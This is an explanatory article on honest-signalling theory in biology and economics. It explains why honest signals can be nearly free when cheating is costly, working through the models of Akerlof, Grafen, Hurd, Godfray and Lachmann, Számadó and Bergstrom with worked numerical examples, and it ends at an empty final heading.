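# Equilibrium cost and the cost of cheating in honest signalling

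## Signals, conflicts of interest and two kinds of cost

Signalling theory studies how one party passes hidden information to another when the two may want different things. Biologists apply it to birdsong, begging chicks and peacocks' tails, and economists to advertising and job applications. If a false signal would bring a better mate or a better price, something has to stop signallers from sending it. By the end of the twentieth century, the dominant explanation in biology was that honest signals are costly and that this cost makes them honest. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) rejected this explanation in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, proving that truthful signals can cost signallers almost nothing, provided that lying would cost them enough.

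### A seller who knows and a buyer who does not

The standard everyday example is the used car, which Akerlof chose in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) because it is easy to follow. An owner who has driven a car for two years has a good idea whether it is sound, but a buyer who looks it over for half an hour does not. Because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, both kinds sell at the same price, which is so low that owners of good cars keep them.

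Akerlof gave a numerical version in which the whole market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer has quality *p*/2, which is worth ¾*p* to a buyer, so no buyer will pay *p*. This is true at every price, so nobody trades, and the lost gains from trade average half a unit of value per car.

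These trades would take place if buyers could believe what sellers said about each car. But the owner of a bad car wants to say the same thing as the owner of a good one, and buyers know this.

In signalling theory, the seller is the signaller, who knows something and sends a signal about it, and the buyer is the receiver, who acts on the signal. The signaller's quality is the hidden trait that the signal is about, such as the condition of a car, the health of a bird or the hunger of a chick. A signal is honest if the receiver can correctly infer the signaller's quality from it, even if the signal isn't literally true. If every dealer in town overstated fuel economy by exactly five miles per gallon, buyers would learn to subtract five, and the dealers' claims would count as honest.

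Seller and buyer have a conflict of interest because the seller gains whenever the buyer's estimate of the car goes up, even if it is wrong, while the buyer gains from an accurate estimate. In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, Grafen (1990) called signals sent under such a conflict persuasive and contrasted them with informative signals, such as those that worker honeybees exchange about the location of food. If all the workers are daughters of one queen that mated once, none of them profits from another's mistake, so none is tempted to mislead the others. Conflict is rarely total, though. In Akerlof's market, sellers and buyers both lose when trade collapses, so both would be better off with a signal that buyers could trust. Lying can destroy that shared benefit. According to *Communication and Common Interest*, receivers have no reason to listen where lying is common, and once nobody listens,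 signallers have no reason to signal.

### How much a signal reveals

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The signallers' strategy is a rule for which signal to send at each quality, and the receivers' strategy is a rule for how to respond to each signal.

Equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns. Some car dealers might sell cars that do 10 miles to the gallon, others 20 and others 30. In a separating equilibrium, each kind of dealer makes a different claim, and the buyer can infer the true figure from it. In a pooling equilibrium, they all make the same claim ("very economical"), and the buyer learns nothing from it. A hybrid equilibrium, which Lachmann and colleagues call "semipooling", partly reveals quality. For example, every dealer with a 30-mpg car might claim 30, and so might some dealers with 20-mpg cars.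 A claim of 30 would then raise the buyer's estimate, but the car might still do only 20.

Pooling is stable because receivers do best to ignore a signal that every signaller sends, and no signaller gains by changing a signal that receivers ignore. It can also be hard to escape. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* discusses evolutionary models in which sender and receiver both benefit when the receiver's action fits the state of the world, so nobody has a motive to lie. Populations in these models still frequently end up pooling when one state is more probable than the other, because acting as if the more probable state held works well enough. So a separating equilibrium needs explaining even without a conflict of interest, and a conflict adds the incentive to cheat.

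### What signallers pay and what cheats would pay

Sending a signal may have a cost, which can depend on both the signal and who sends it. The cost function gives the cost of every signal for signallers of every quality, including signals that nobody sends at equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, all signallers of the same quality send the same signal, and the cost of that signal to them is their equilibrium cost. The cost of cheating is the extra cost they would bear if they instead sent a signal that overstated their quality.

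Let *D*(*q*, *s*) be the cost of signal *s* to a signaller of quality *q*, and label each signal by the quality it advertises. The equilibrium cost is then *D*(*q*, *q*). The cost of cheating by claiming some higher quality *q*′ is *D*(*q*, *q*′) − *D*(*q*, *q*). Signalling is honest if, for every signaller and every possible overstatement, this difference is at least as large as what the signaller would gain by overstating.

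Equilibrium cost and the cost of cheating can differ. Suppose that buyers pay $1,000 more for a car they believe does 30 mpg than for one they believe does 20, and that claiming 20 mpg is always free. The invented figures below describe three markets.

| What a claim of 30 mpg involves | Cost to the owner of a 30-mpg car | Cost to the owner of a 20-mpg car | Does the owner of the 20-mpg car gain by claiming 30? |
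|---|---|---|---|
| A road-test certificate, which a thirstier car can get only after expensive tampering | $400 | $1,500 | No, loses $500 |
| A spoken claim, with a lawsuit certain to follow if it is false | $0 | $1,500 | No, loses $500 |
| An advertisement at a fixed price | $400 | $400 | Yes, gains $600 |

Cheating costs $1,500 with both the certificate and the spoken claim, and dealers tell the truth in both cases. But the honest owner of a 30-mpg car pays $400 for the certificate and nothing for the spoken claim. That owner also pays $400 for the advertisement, but paying it doesn't keep dealers honest, because the owner of the worse car is willing to pay it too. Buyers who see the same advertisement from everyone will stop paying the extra $1,000.

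The certificate has a production cost, which comes from making or carrying the signal. The lawsuit is a socially imposed cost, which receivers or third parties inflict on a signaller they believe is cheating. Economists had studied production costs before biologists modelled them. In *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the subject, Penn and Számadó (2019) describe Michael Spence's job-market model of the 1970s, in which employers can learn something about applicants from a degree only if able applicants can earn it at lower cost.

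A second distinction, between total and marginal cost, matters when signals vary by degree, as the length of a tail or the loudness of a call does. The most likely lie is then a small one. A dealer whose car does exactly 20 mpg might consider claiming 20.1. The dealer would weigh the slightly higher price against the marginal cost, which is the change in cost from sending a slightly stronger signal. The total cost hardly matters, since the dealer pays nearly all of it either way. A dealer who has already spent $5,000 on advertising will exaggerate a little further if another $10 brings in $50, while one who has spent nothing will stay honest if the first small exaggeration costs $100 and brings in $50. Where costs and gains change smoothly, a separating equilibrium requires marginal cost to equal marginal gain at the honest signal. Lachmann and colleagues therefore attribute honesty to the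 derivative, or slope, of signal cost rather than its level.

This makes it hard to find out why a particular signal is honest. When nobody cheats, nobody pays the cost of cheating, so an observer can record only equilibrium costs. In the market with the spoken claim, an observer would find dealers talking for free, no lawsuits, and buyers who believe what they hear. The $1,500 would appear in no one's accounts, although dealers would lie without it. In the market with certificates, an observer would find the $400 and might well credit it with keeping dealers honest, although they are honest because a cheat would face a larger bill.

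More data of the same sort do not help much. In Grafen's model, the males with the largest displays also have the highest quality and the highest net fitness (survival and mating success taken together), so a survey of males would find that larger displays go with greater success. Observing cheats would reveal some of the missing costs, but the sample would be biased. Grafen argued that cheats differ from other signallers in what the signal costs them, and if the animals that cheat are those that can do so at low cost, their costs are a poor guide to what cheating would cost the rest. Lachmann and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to alter signals experimentally and see what happens to the animals that carry them.

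### The handicap principle

The best-known theory of honest signals attributes their honesty to the cost that signallers actually incur. Amotz Zahavi, an Israeli biologist, proposed in *Mate Selection* (1975) that females prefer conspicuous ornaments because the ornaments are a burden, an idea he called the handicap principle. A peacock's tail makes him easier for predators to see and probably slower to escape them, so a male who survives with a long tail has passed a test, and a longer tail is a harder test. A poor-quality male cannot fake quality by growing a long tail, because the handicap would kill him. The female loses something, since her mate and sons carry the burden too, but she can be sure of her mate's quality. Zahavi cautioned in 1975 that his examples did not prove the principle. Penn and Számadó trace how he later extended it to all biological signals and came to hold that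 waste itself makes a signal reliable. In 1977 he also suggested that the same handicap costs a high-quality male less than a low-quality one, which Penn and Számadó regard as a separate and much better hypothesis.

Many biologists were sceptical, and the first mathematical models of Zahavi's argument failed to support it. Alan Grafen's 1990 model changed their minds. Each male in the model chooses how much to advertise, given his quality, and females infer his quality from the advertising. Grafen showed that an honest equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions. He also argued that at any equilibrium where better males advertise more and males benefit from a higher estimate, the signals must be honest and costly, and the marginal cost must weigh more heavily on worse males. This second result made the handicap principle look like a law of signalling rather than one way signalling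 might work. Grafen wrote that "only costs enforce honesty" and declared Zahavi's major claims "vindicated". Prominent critics agreed. According to Penn and Számadó, John Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi at a Royal Society meeting, and Richard Dawkins withdrew his objections in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*.

Grafen's argument, however, is about marginal cost: a male stops at a given level of advertising only if a little more would cost him at least as much as it gained. Most readers took away a claim about total cost, that honest males must bear a real expense. Penn and Számadó object that the equations support only the marginal claim. The two are easy to confuse because, if each small increase in a signal costs something, a male near the top of the scale seems to have borne the cost of every increase below him. Theorists already knew that honest signals could have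 an arbitrarily low cost when only a few distinct signals exist, as in the market with the spoken claim, but they thought this impossible for signals that vary continuously. Yet the temptation to exaggerate begins at a signaller's true quality, so only the increases above that point have to cost enough to deter it. This leaves open whether the increases below that point have to cost anything, and so whether honest signallers must bear a cost when interests conflict.

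## The proof that honest signals can be free

### Two qualities and two signals

Honest signals can be free even in the simplest signalling game, which has only two qualities and two signals. Hurd (1995) described such a game in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*. The signaller has high or low quality and sends a strong or a weak signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the quality, then accepts or rejects the signaller. For example, the signaller might be a male bird that either grows green plumage or doesn't, and the receiver a female that chooses whether to mate with him. The receiver does best to accept only high-quality signallers, but every signaller wants to be accepted, so low-quality signallers and receivers have a conflict of interest.

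Each side has four possible strategies because it chooses between two actions in each of two situations. Only four of the 16 pairings transmit any information, and those four are the same apart from the labels on the signals and responses. So the only distinct candidate for an honest equilibrium is the one in which high-quality signallers send the strong signal, low-quality signallers send the weak one, and receivers accept only signallers who send the strong one.

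Let *V* be how much more acceptance is worth to a signaller than rejection. Let *C*(high) be the extra cost of the strong signal, compared with the weak one, to a high-quality signaller, and *C*(low) the extra cost to a low-quality signaller. The candidate is an equilibrium if

*C*(low) > *V* > *C*(high).

The left half of the inequality keeps low-quality signallers from faking, since the strong signal would cost them more than acceptance is worth. The right half makes the strong signal worth sending for high-quality signallers. It requires only that their cost be less than *V*, so their cost can be zero.

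Suppose that being believed is worth 10. Three pairs of costs then give three different outcomes.

| Extra cost to high quality | Extra cost to low quality | High quality's net gain from the strong signal | Low quality's net gain from faking it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | Honest and free |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | −2 | Honest and costly |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 | Costly, but low-quality signallers fake it |

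The signal is honest only if it costs high-quality signallers less than 10 and fakers more than 10. If faking costs 12, raising the cost to high-quality signallers from 0 to 8 wastes 8 without making the signal more honest. But if the cost of faking then falls from 12 to 9, the signal is no longer honest, although high-quality signallers still bear a cost of 8. Everyone gains by sending it, so receivers can learn nothing from it, even though it is costly and costs worse signallers more.

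Hurd compared this condition with Grafen's claims that signals of quality are honest, costly, and costlier for worse signallers. In the two-signal game, an honest equilibrium requires the strong signal to cost low-quality signallers more than high-quality ones, but it needn't cost high-quality signallers anything. *C*(high) can even be negative, which means high-quality signallers would benefit from the strong signal even if nobody saw it. Hurd's example is a bird that catches insects in flight and flies better with a long tail. High-quality males can grow one at essentially no cost, while low-quality males do better to use the resources for something else, such as their immune systems. Females can then pick out good mates by their tails.

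Biologists often reserve the word "signal" for traits that evolved to communicate, so such a tail may not count as one. Hurd conceded that traits with negative costs should perhaps be called cues instead. This objection is weaker when the cost is zero, because a trait that brings its bearer no other benefit may well have evolved to communicate. Hurd gave the warning colours of unpalatable animals as a possible example.

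Before Hurd, Magnus Enquist had shown in 1985 that honest signalling could be stable without costly signals. In his model, weak and strong animals exchange free signals before deciding whether to fight. In 1999, Számadó found low-cost honest signals in another game with discrete signals.

### Why a continuous scale looked different

Like other theorists at the time, Hurd doubted that honest signals could still be free if they varied on a continuous scale. He thought he could separate the cost of honest signalling from the cost of cheating only because his game had discrete signals. With two signals, a low-quality signaller must make one big jump to lie, and it is easy to imagine that jump being costly for some signallers and free for others.

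Suppose instead that quality comes in 100 steps, and that each step up in the receiver's estimate is worth 0.1. Honest signals can still be free if every signal up to a signaller's own step costs nothing and every step beyond it costs at least 0.1. But signallers on neighbouring steps are now nearly identical, and the same signal has to be free for one and costly for the other. Adding more steps makes neighbours even more alike. On a continuous scale, a tiny change in quality or in the signal should make only a tiny change in cost, so it was reasonable to suspect that honest signals could no longer be free.

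The proof first appeared in *The Death of Costly Signalling?*, a working paper by Lachmann, Bergstrom and Számadó (2000) that they revised into their 2001 article. They were partly motivated by field studies, which did not always find the costs that the theory was thought to predict. Biologists had been looking for special mechanisms to explain each exception. Lachmann and colleagues argued that none was needed, because the theory had never required honest signallers to bear a cost.

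### The toy model

Their argument starts from a deliberately extreme cost function. For a signaller of quality *q* sending signal *s*,

*D*(*q*, *s*) = 0 if *s* ≤ *q*, and *D*(*q*, *s*) = ∞ if *s* > *q*.

In the proof, a male can signal up to his true quality at no cost, but any higher signal kills him. A male of quality 5 would like females to take him for a 6, so his interests conflict with theirs. But if he signals 5.1 he dies, and if he signals 4.9 he looks worse and avoids no cost, so he signals 5. Whether by reasoning or evolution, every other male also signals his true quality, and females do best to believe the signals. The signals therefore reveal quality exactly and cost nothing.

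This shows that honest signals need not be costly in continuous signalling. But honesty might be free only because the cost jumps suddenly from zero to infinity. Lachmann and colleagues acknowledged that real animals are unlikely to face such a jump, so they asked whether honest signals could also be free under a smooth cost function.

### The proof for smooth costs

Label each signal by the quality it advertises, as before. Let *R*(*q*′) be the receiver's best response to a signaller of quality *q*′, and let *H*(*q*, *r*) be the benefit to a signaller of quality *q* from response *r*. In a separating equilibrium receivers believe the signal, so a signaller of quality *q* who advertises *q*′ gets

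*H*(*q*, *R*(*q*′)) − *D*(*q*, *q*′).

Signalling is honest if, for every *q*, this payoff is highest at *q*′ = *q*. Lachmann and colleagues picked a baseline signal, *q*₀, and set its cost to zero for every signaller, so that it can stand for not signalling at all. No other signal costs less.

The first step concerns small lies. At a smooth maximum, a slightly stronger signal must add as much cost as benefit, so

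∂*D*(*q*, *q*′)/∂*q*′ = ∂*H*(*q*, *R*(*q*′))/∂*q*′ at *q*′ = *q*.

If the marginal cost at the truth were lower than the marginal benefit, the signaller would gain by exaggerating a little, and if it were higher, by holding back. The two must therefore be equal, so marginal cost at the truth can't be zero as long as signallers benefit from looking better.

The second step is to find the total cost. Take one signaller of quality *q* and imagine strengthening its signal gradually from *q*₀ to *q*. Since the baseline signal is free, the total is the sum of the marginal costs along the way:

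*D*(*q*, *q*) = ∫ ∂*D*(*q*, *q*′)/∂*q*′ d*q*′, taken from *q*′ = *q*₀ to *q*′ = *q*.

Honesty fixes the marginal cost at only one point in this sum, the upper end, where *q*′ = *q*. At weaker signals the marginal cost can stay close to zero, then rise steeply to the required value just before the signal reaches the truth. The total cost is the area under this curve, and we can make it as small as we like by starting the rise later and making it steeper.

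Advertising a quality of 2.1 can cost a signaller of quality 2 enough to deter it, but cost a signaller of quality 5 almost nothing. A signaller of quality 5 therefore need not bear the marginal costs that deter signallers of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4 from exaggerating. It would have to bear them only if a given signal cost everyone the same, as H. C. J. Godfray assumed in his 1991 model of begging chicks.

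Low marginal costs below the truth also discourage understatement. A signaller who understates loses some of the receiver's good opinion, and saves almost nothing if weaker signals cost nearly as much. Above the truth, the marginal costs must add up to at least the gain from each exaggeration. The marginal cost can keep rising steeply past the truth, or level off above the marginal benefit.

### How curvature limits cheapness

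The climb can't be infinitely steep if costs are smooth, and this puts a floor under the equilibrium cost. Lachmann and colleagues noted that the second derivative of the cost function, or its curvature, sets a lower bound. A short calculation gives its size. Let *m* be the marginal cost at the truth, and suppose that marginal cost changes by at most *M* for each unit of signal. At a distance *x* below the truth, the marginal cost is then at least *m* − *Mx*, which stays positive until *x* reaches *m*/*M*. The cost that builds up over this stretch is at least the area of a triangle with height *m* and base *m*/*M*, so

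*D*(*q*, *q*) ≥ *m*²/(2*M*).

An honest signaller at least *m*/*M* from the baseline has a cost of at least 0.05 if *m* is 1 and *M* is 10, and at least 0.0005 if *M* is 1,000. The lower bound is smaller for signallers closer to the baseline, because they don't have room for the whole triangle.

The "free" signals of the smooth proof have an arbitrarily small cost rather than zero cost. For any positive amount, there is a smooth cost function under which signals are honest and cost no signaller more than that amount. The cost can be exactly zero in the toy model because the curvature there has no limit.

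The proof also lets the theorist choose the cost function, but the one it needs may not occur in nature. Lachmann and colleagues did not predict that signals in nature would generally be free. They said this depends on whether a signalling system can "find" a cost function that changes abruptly around the truth.

### A smooth example

An invented cost function makes the argument easier to check. Suppose that being taken for quality *q*′ is worth *q*′ to every signaller, and that the cost of advertising *q*′ is

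*D*(*q*, *q*′) = (1/*k*)[exp(*k*(*q*′ − *q*)) − exp(−*k*(*q* − *q*₀))],

where *q*₀ is the lowest quality and *k* is a positive number that sets how sharply costs rise. At *q*′ = *q*₀ the two exponentials are equal, so the lowest signal is free for everyone. The marginal cost is exp(*k*(*q*′ − *q*)). It is below 1 for any signal weaker than the truth, exactly 1 at the truth and above 1 for any exaggeration. The marginal benefit is always 1, so telling the truth is the best choice for every signaller.

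The cost of an honest signal is (1/*k*)[1 − exp(−*k*(*q* − *q*₀))], which is less than 1/*k* for everyone. The table gives this cost for a signaller whose quality is 1 above the lowest. It also shows what happens if that signaller overstates its quality by 0.1 and so gains 0.1.

| *k* | Cost of the honest signal | Extra cost of overstating by 0.1 | Net loss from overstating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
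| 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 220 | 220 |

As *k* rises, the cost to honest signallers falls and the cost that cheats would face rises. Treating a high cost of honest signals as a sign of strong protection against lying would therefore rank these three systems in the wrong order. Measuring marginal cost at the truth would not help either, since it is 1 in every row.

A signaller loses almost nothing by telling a small lie, unlike a large one. With *k* at 10, overstating by 0.01 brings a gain of 0.01 and an extra cost of about 0.0105, for a net loss of only 0.0005. This is true of any smooth system, because marginal cost equals marginal benefit when the signal is honest.

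The figure of 220 might suggest that nearly free honesty requires monstrous penalties for cheating. It doesn't. That number comes from the exponential, which keeps climbing after it has done its work. Suppose that the marginal cost is instead

1 + (2/π) arctan(*b*(*q*′ − *q*)),

where *b* sets the sharpness. Well below the truth this is close to 0, at the truth it is exactly 1, and well above the truth it levels off just under 2. With *b* at 1,000, an honest signaller whose quality is 1 above the lowest pays about 0.005, and overstating by 0.1 costs an extra 0.196. The cheat pays not quite double what the lie brings in, and honest signallers still pay almost nothing. What matters is that the marginal cost changes quickly around the truth.

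### Nearly free versions of two classic models

Lachmann and colleagues used this arctangent shape to rebuild the two models that had done most to convince biologists that honest signals must be costly. They replaced only the cost functions and kept the benefits, the receivers and the conflict of interest.

In their version of Grafen's model of courtship, male quality, *q*, runs from 0.2 to 0.8. A male's fitness is *r*^0.3 × *q*^*s*, where *r* is the female's response and *s* is the strength of his signal. His reward from females is *r*^0.3. The fraction of his fitness he keeps after signalling is *q*^*s*, which shrinks faster for lower-quality males as the signal gets stronger. The female's best response is to set *r* equal to the male's quality. Because fitness is a product here, they took logarithms to separate it into a benefit, 0.3 log *r*, and a cost term.

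When a male signals honestly, the marginal benefit of a better response is 0.3/*q*, which falls from 1.5 for the worst males to about 0.38 for the best. The new cost function therefore has to match a different value for each male. Lachmann and colleagues gave each male a marginal cost that is nearly zero for weak signals, equals 0.3/*q* for the honest signal and approaches twice that for strong exaggerations. In the example they plotted, no male's cost exceeds 0.01 at equilibrium, which on a logarithmic scale is about 1% of his fitness.

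With the original cost term *q*^*s*, the same formulas imply that a male of quality 0.5 loses about 16% of his fitness, assuming the worst males don't signal at all. Females learn exactly as much in both versions.

Godfray's model concerns a chick begging for food. The chick's condition *q* runs from 0.5 to 2.5, with lower values for hungrier chicks. An amount of food *r* gives the chick a benefit of 1 − exp(−*rq*) and reduces the parent's future offspring by 0.08*r*. The parent does best by giving (1/*q*) log(*q*/0.08), which is about 3.7 for the hungriest chick and 1.4 for the best fed. The future offspring will be the chick's full siblings, so the chick counts their loss at half weight. If the chick could choose the amount, the hungriest would take about 5.1 and the best fed about 1.7.

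At the amount the parent wants to give, a little more food gains the chick 0.08 per unit directly but loses it 0.04 through its siblings. The net gain is 0.04 per unit for every chick, so an honest cost function needs a marginal cost of 0.04 at the honest signal. Lachmann and colleagues again let the marginal cost rise from nearly zero for weaker begging to nearly 0.08 for exaggerated begging.

The resulting equilibrium cost is tiny, although the paper is inconsistent about its upper limit, which is 0.0001 in the text and 0.001 in the caption to the graph. Either figure is negligible next to the food's benefit to the chick, which is at least 0.84 at equilibrium. If begging were equally costly for every chick, the hungriest would incur a cost of about 0.09.

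### Free, or better than free

Bergstrom, Számadó and Lachmann returned to the problem in *Separating equilibria in continuous signalling games* (2002), which introduced a simpler method for finding separating equilibria and again found some with low signal costs despite conflicting interests. They also considered cases where the least costly signal differs between signallers, as when animals of different quality would naturally grow to different sizes. If others judge quality by such a trait, signallers will exaggerate it beyond the level that would otherwise suit them best. Low signal costs therefore don't imply that honest signals will look modest.

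Earlier models of begging predicted a single equilibrium cost, proportional to what the parent loses by feeding the chick. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, pointed out that this prediction holds only if the cost of a signal doesn't depend on the chick's condition. If it does, many different costs are compatible with honesty. The marginal cost at the honest signal is the same in every case, but the total cost varies, so researchers have no single predicted total to check.

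A more general proof followed in Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They expanded the cost function around the honest signal as a Taylor series, which breaks a smooth function into a constant, a slope, a curvature and higher terms. When costs and benefits simply add up, each of the first three parts has its own job:

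- The constant is the equilibrium cost, which can vary with quality.
- The slope has to cancel the marginal benefit of a stronger signal.
- The curvature has to be large enough to make the honest signal a maximum.

After the cancelling, a signaller who departs from the truth by a small amount *x* loses about ε*x*², where ε is any positive number. The constant doesn't appear in this loss, so honesty is equally stable whether the constant is positive, zero or negative, or rises and falls as quality increases. When fitness is a product, as in Grafen's model, the parts separate less neatly, but Számadó and colleagues showed that free and even beneficial honest signals exist there too.

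This goes further than the 2001 proof, which allowed costs arbitrarily close to zero but not zero itself. The difference depends partly on where one sets the zero point of the cost scale. In the exponential example above, replacing the second exponential with 1 makes the cost (1/*k*)[exp(*k*(*q*′ − *q*)) − 1]. Every honest signal then has zero cost, but all weaker signals, including the lowest one, have a negative cost, so signallers would receive a small bonus for understating their quality. The difference in cost between an honest signal and no signal is the same as before, and so is every incentive to lie or tell the truth.

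If costs are smooth and signallers can gain from exaggerating, a slightly weaker signal must always cost slightly less than the honest one. An honest signal can therefore cost exactly nothing only if some weaker signal leaves its sender better off than the baseline does, leaving aside how receivers respond. Hurd's bird with the aerodynamic tail could meet this condition. Without such a side benefit, the cost of an honest signal can be extremely small but not zero when costs are smooth.

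Számadó is an author on all of these later papers, so they aren't independent confirmation. This matters less for a theorem than for an experiment, because anyone can check the algebra. Hurd had also reached the same conclusion separately for two signals.

The proofs show that low-cost honest equilibria exist, but not that signallers and receivers will reach one. In the toy model, for instance, there is also an equilibrium in which every male sends the lowest signal and females ignore it. Számadó and colleagues made the same point about equilibrium models generally. A population may settle on partly or wholly dishonest signals, and working out where it ends up requires a model of how strategies change over time.

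They also found a gap in how these models define honesty. The equations determine how much the signaller asks for, but not the physical strength of the signal. Signal strength can therefore rise and then fall with quality, so that signallers of two different qualities send the same signal. A receiver couldn't tell them apart, even though the equilibrium counts as honest under the equations. The 2001 proof avoids this by assuming that each quality has its own signal.

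### What a test has to measure

If the proof is right, a signal's cost at equilibrium is not evidence for or against the theory. Lachmann and colleagues therefore concluded that tests should measure the cost of departing from equilibrium, which calls for experiments that make signals stronger or weaker than they naturally are.

In the two-signal game, where the costs are 8 and 12, observing honest animals reveals only the 8. To measure the 12, such an experiment has to give low-quality animals the strong signal. It also has to measure the benefit of a false signal, because a cost of 12 deters faking if being believed is worth 10 but not if it is worth 15. The cost and benefit must be in the same units, such as surviving offspring.

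This is one reason Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, preferred to describe honesty in terms of signalling trade-offs. A signalling trade-off is the balance between what a signaller gains and loses by signalling more strongly, and it can differ with the signaller's quality. They pointed out that in Grafen's model, a male at his best signal level loses fitness if he signals either more or less strongly. The cost of the signal can't explain both losses, because a weaker signal costs less. A male who signals less strongly loses more in mating success than he gains in survival, and one who signals more strongly loses more in survival than he gains in mating success.

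A small lie leaves the signaller only slightly worse off, so an experimenter who exaggerates signals slightly may detect no harm even in a perfectly honest system. In the exponential example with *k* at 10, overstating by 0.01 loses 0.0005, while overstating by 0.1 loses about 0.07, roughly 140 times as much. Testing several sizes of exaggeration can show how fast the loss grows. This growth, together with the gain from being believed, distinguishes a stable honest signal from one that happens to be costly.

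## Which assumptions make honest signals costly again

Honest signals can be free only if the cost function depends on the signaller's quality and rises steeply as soon as a signal exaggerates that quality. Real signallers' cost functions may lack either property, and honest signals are then costly again.

### One begging cost for every chick

Godfray's model of begging lacks the first property. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* calls it the most influential model of costly signalling between parents and offspring. In the model, a given level of begging costs every chick the same, however hungry it is. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues suggest in *Honest signalling made simple* that this could be true if begging takes little energy but attracts predators. The signal can still be honest because hungry chicks gain more from extra food, so they have more reason to beg.

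Every chick would still gain 0.04 per unit from slightly more food than its parent wants to give, so an honest request must have a marginal cost of 0.04. If each chick had its own cost schedule, this condition would fix the marginal cost at only one point on each schedule.

But all chicks in Godfray's model share one schedule. The best-fed chick receives about 1.38 units of food and the hungriest about 3.67, and every amount in between is some chick's honest request. The marginal cost must therefore be 0.04 at every point along the way, and there is no stretch where it can fall to zero. If the best-fed chick pays nothing, the hungriest pays

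0.04 × (3.67 − 1.38) ≈ 0.09.

This figure is calculated from Godfray's published functions rather than measured. The food is worth 0.84 to the hungriest chick, so begging uses up about 11% of that benefit.

In this model the equilibrium cost must equal the cost of cheating, because a hungry chick that begs hard bears the same cost that deters a well-fed chick from doing so. The same is true of two-signal games in which the strong signal costs everyone the same. To deter low-quality signallers, the signal must cost more than acceptance is worth to them, so it can't be free for high-quality signallers.

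The cost of an honest signal depends on how strongly parent and chick disagree. In the calculation above, the parent gives full weight to the chick's welfare. In *One problem, too many solutions*, Számadó and colleagues instead gave it half weight, since a parent shares half its genes with a chick. The parent then gives less food, between 1.10 and 2.28 units over the same range of hunger, and the marginal cost has to be 0.12. The hungriest chick's signal now costs it about 0.14, or about a fifth of the 0.68 it gains from the food.

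The model also depends on a limit to how hungry chicks can be. With the first set of numbers, the parent's best ration rises as a chick's condition falls to about 0.22, then shrinks below that point because food does the chick too little good. Two chicks in different conditions would then make the same request. Számadó and colleagues point out that the model avoids this problem by leaving out every condition below 0.5.

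### Costs that depend on hunger

Besides the shared schedule, Számadó and colleagues found another cost function that keeps begging honest, in which the cost is proportional to what the extra food is worth to the chick. If the parent gives full weight to the chick, the cost is half of that value. A given request then costs hungrier chicks more. They also proved that begging stays honest under any mix of the two functions whose weights add up to 1. One example uses weights of 5 and −4, which makes some of the honest costs negative.

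The table applies all three cost functions to the chicks in the first calculation. Again, the figures are arithmetic from the published functions.

| Chick's condition | Food received | Honest cost if all chicks pay the same | Honest cost if hungrier chicks pay more | Honest cost in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hungriest) | 3.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.23 |
| 1.0 | 2.53 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
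| 1.5 | 1.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 2.5 (best fed) | 1.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Parents learn the same thing in all three cases, but the protection against lying differs. If the best-fed chick begged as hard as the hungriest one, it would lose about 0.15 under the shared schedule, 0.08 when begging costs hungrier chicks more, and 0.45 in the mixture. Protection is therefore weakest in the second case, where honest signals are most costly, and strongest in the mixture, where honest chicks gain from begging.

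The mixture is probably a mathematical curiosity, because it is hard to see what would make begging good for a hungry chick in itself. Even honesty at almost no cost would require moderate begging to cost hungry chicks less than well-fed ones, so that the cost deters only the well-fed. Chisausky and colleagues point out that begging may cost a hungry chick more, because it is in poor condition. If so, honest begging could cost more than the shared schedule implies.

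### What honesty fixes and what it leaves open

These begging costs are special cases of the general solution in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. Számadó and colleagues write a signaller's fitness as *B* + *T*. Here *B* is the benefit of the receiver's response, and *T* is what signalling itself adds or takes away, so a cost is a negative *T*. Let *z* be the amount that the signaller asks for, and *ẑ* the amount that the receiver wants to give a signaller of that quality. The signal is honest if

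*T*(*q*, *z*) = *T*₀(*q*) − *B*′(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″ + ε)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …,

where *B*′ and *B*″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at *ẑ*, and ε is any positive number.

The first term, *T*₀(*q*), is the cost or benefit to honest signallers at equilibrium. The requirement of honesty constrains it so little that it can even oscillate with quality, as in one deliberately unrealistic example.

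The second term cancels the marginal benefit. In the first begging calculation, it does this by subtracting 0.04 for each extra unit. This cancellation sets the equilibrium path, which is how much signallers of each quality ask for.

The third term supplies whatever curvature the benefit lacks. In the begging model, *B*″ is −0.08*q*, which is negative because each extra unit of food helps the chick less than the one before. This curvature is enough to keep begging honest under the shared schedule, even though the schedule is a straight line. In the formula, ε is then 0.04*q*, or 0.02 for the hungriest chick and 0.10 for the best fed. The later terms, shown as dots, can take any value.

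Many biological models multiply fitness components instead of adding them, as Grafen's does. In these models fitness is *B* × *T*, and the formula becomes

*T*(*q*, *z*) = *T*₀ − (*B*′*T*₀/*B*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − [(*T*₀/*B*)(½*B*″ − *B*′²/*B*) + ε](*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

*T*₀ now appears in every term, so the equilibrium cost affects how large the marginal cost has to be. Suppose that a slightly stronger signal would raise a male's mating success by 5%. To keep him honest, it must also cut his chance of survival by 5%. That is a drop of 0.04 if his chance of survival starts at 0.8, but only 0.02 if it starts at 0.4.

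The terms separate again on a logarithmic scale. Relative to not signalling, a free signal now has a *T*₀ of 1 rather than 0. The choice between adding and multiplying can still change what a model predicts. In *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (2022), Fromhage and Henshaw's prediction about what it takes to undermine honesty depends crucially on multiplying mating success by viability.

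### Large lies and silence

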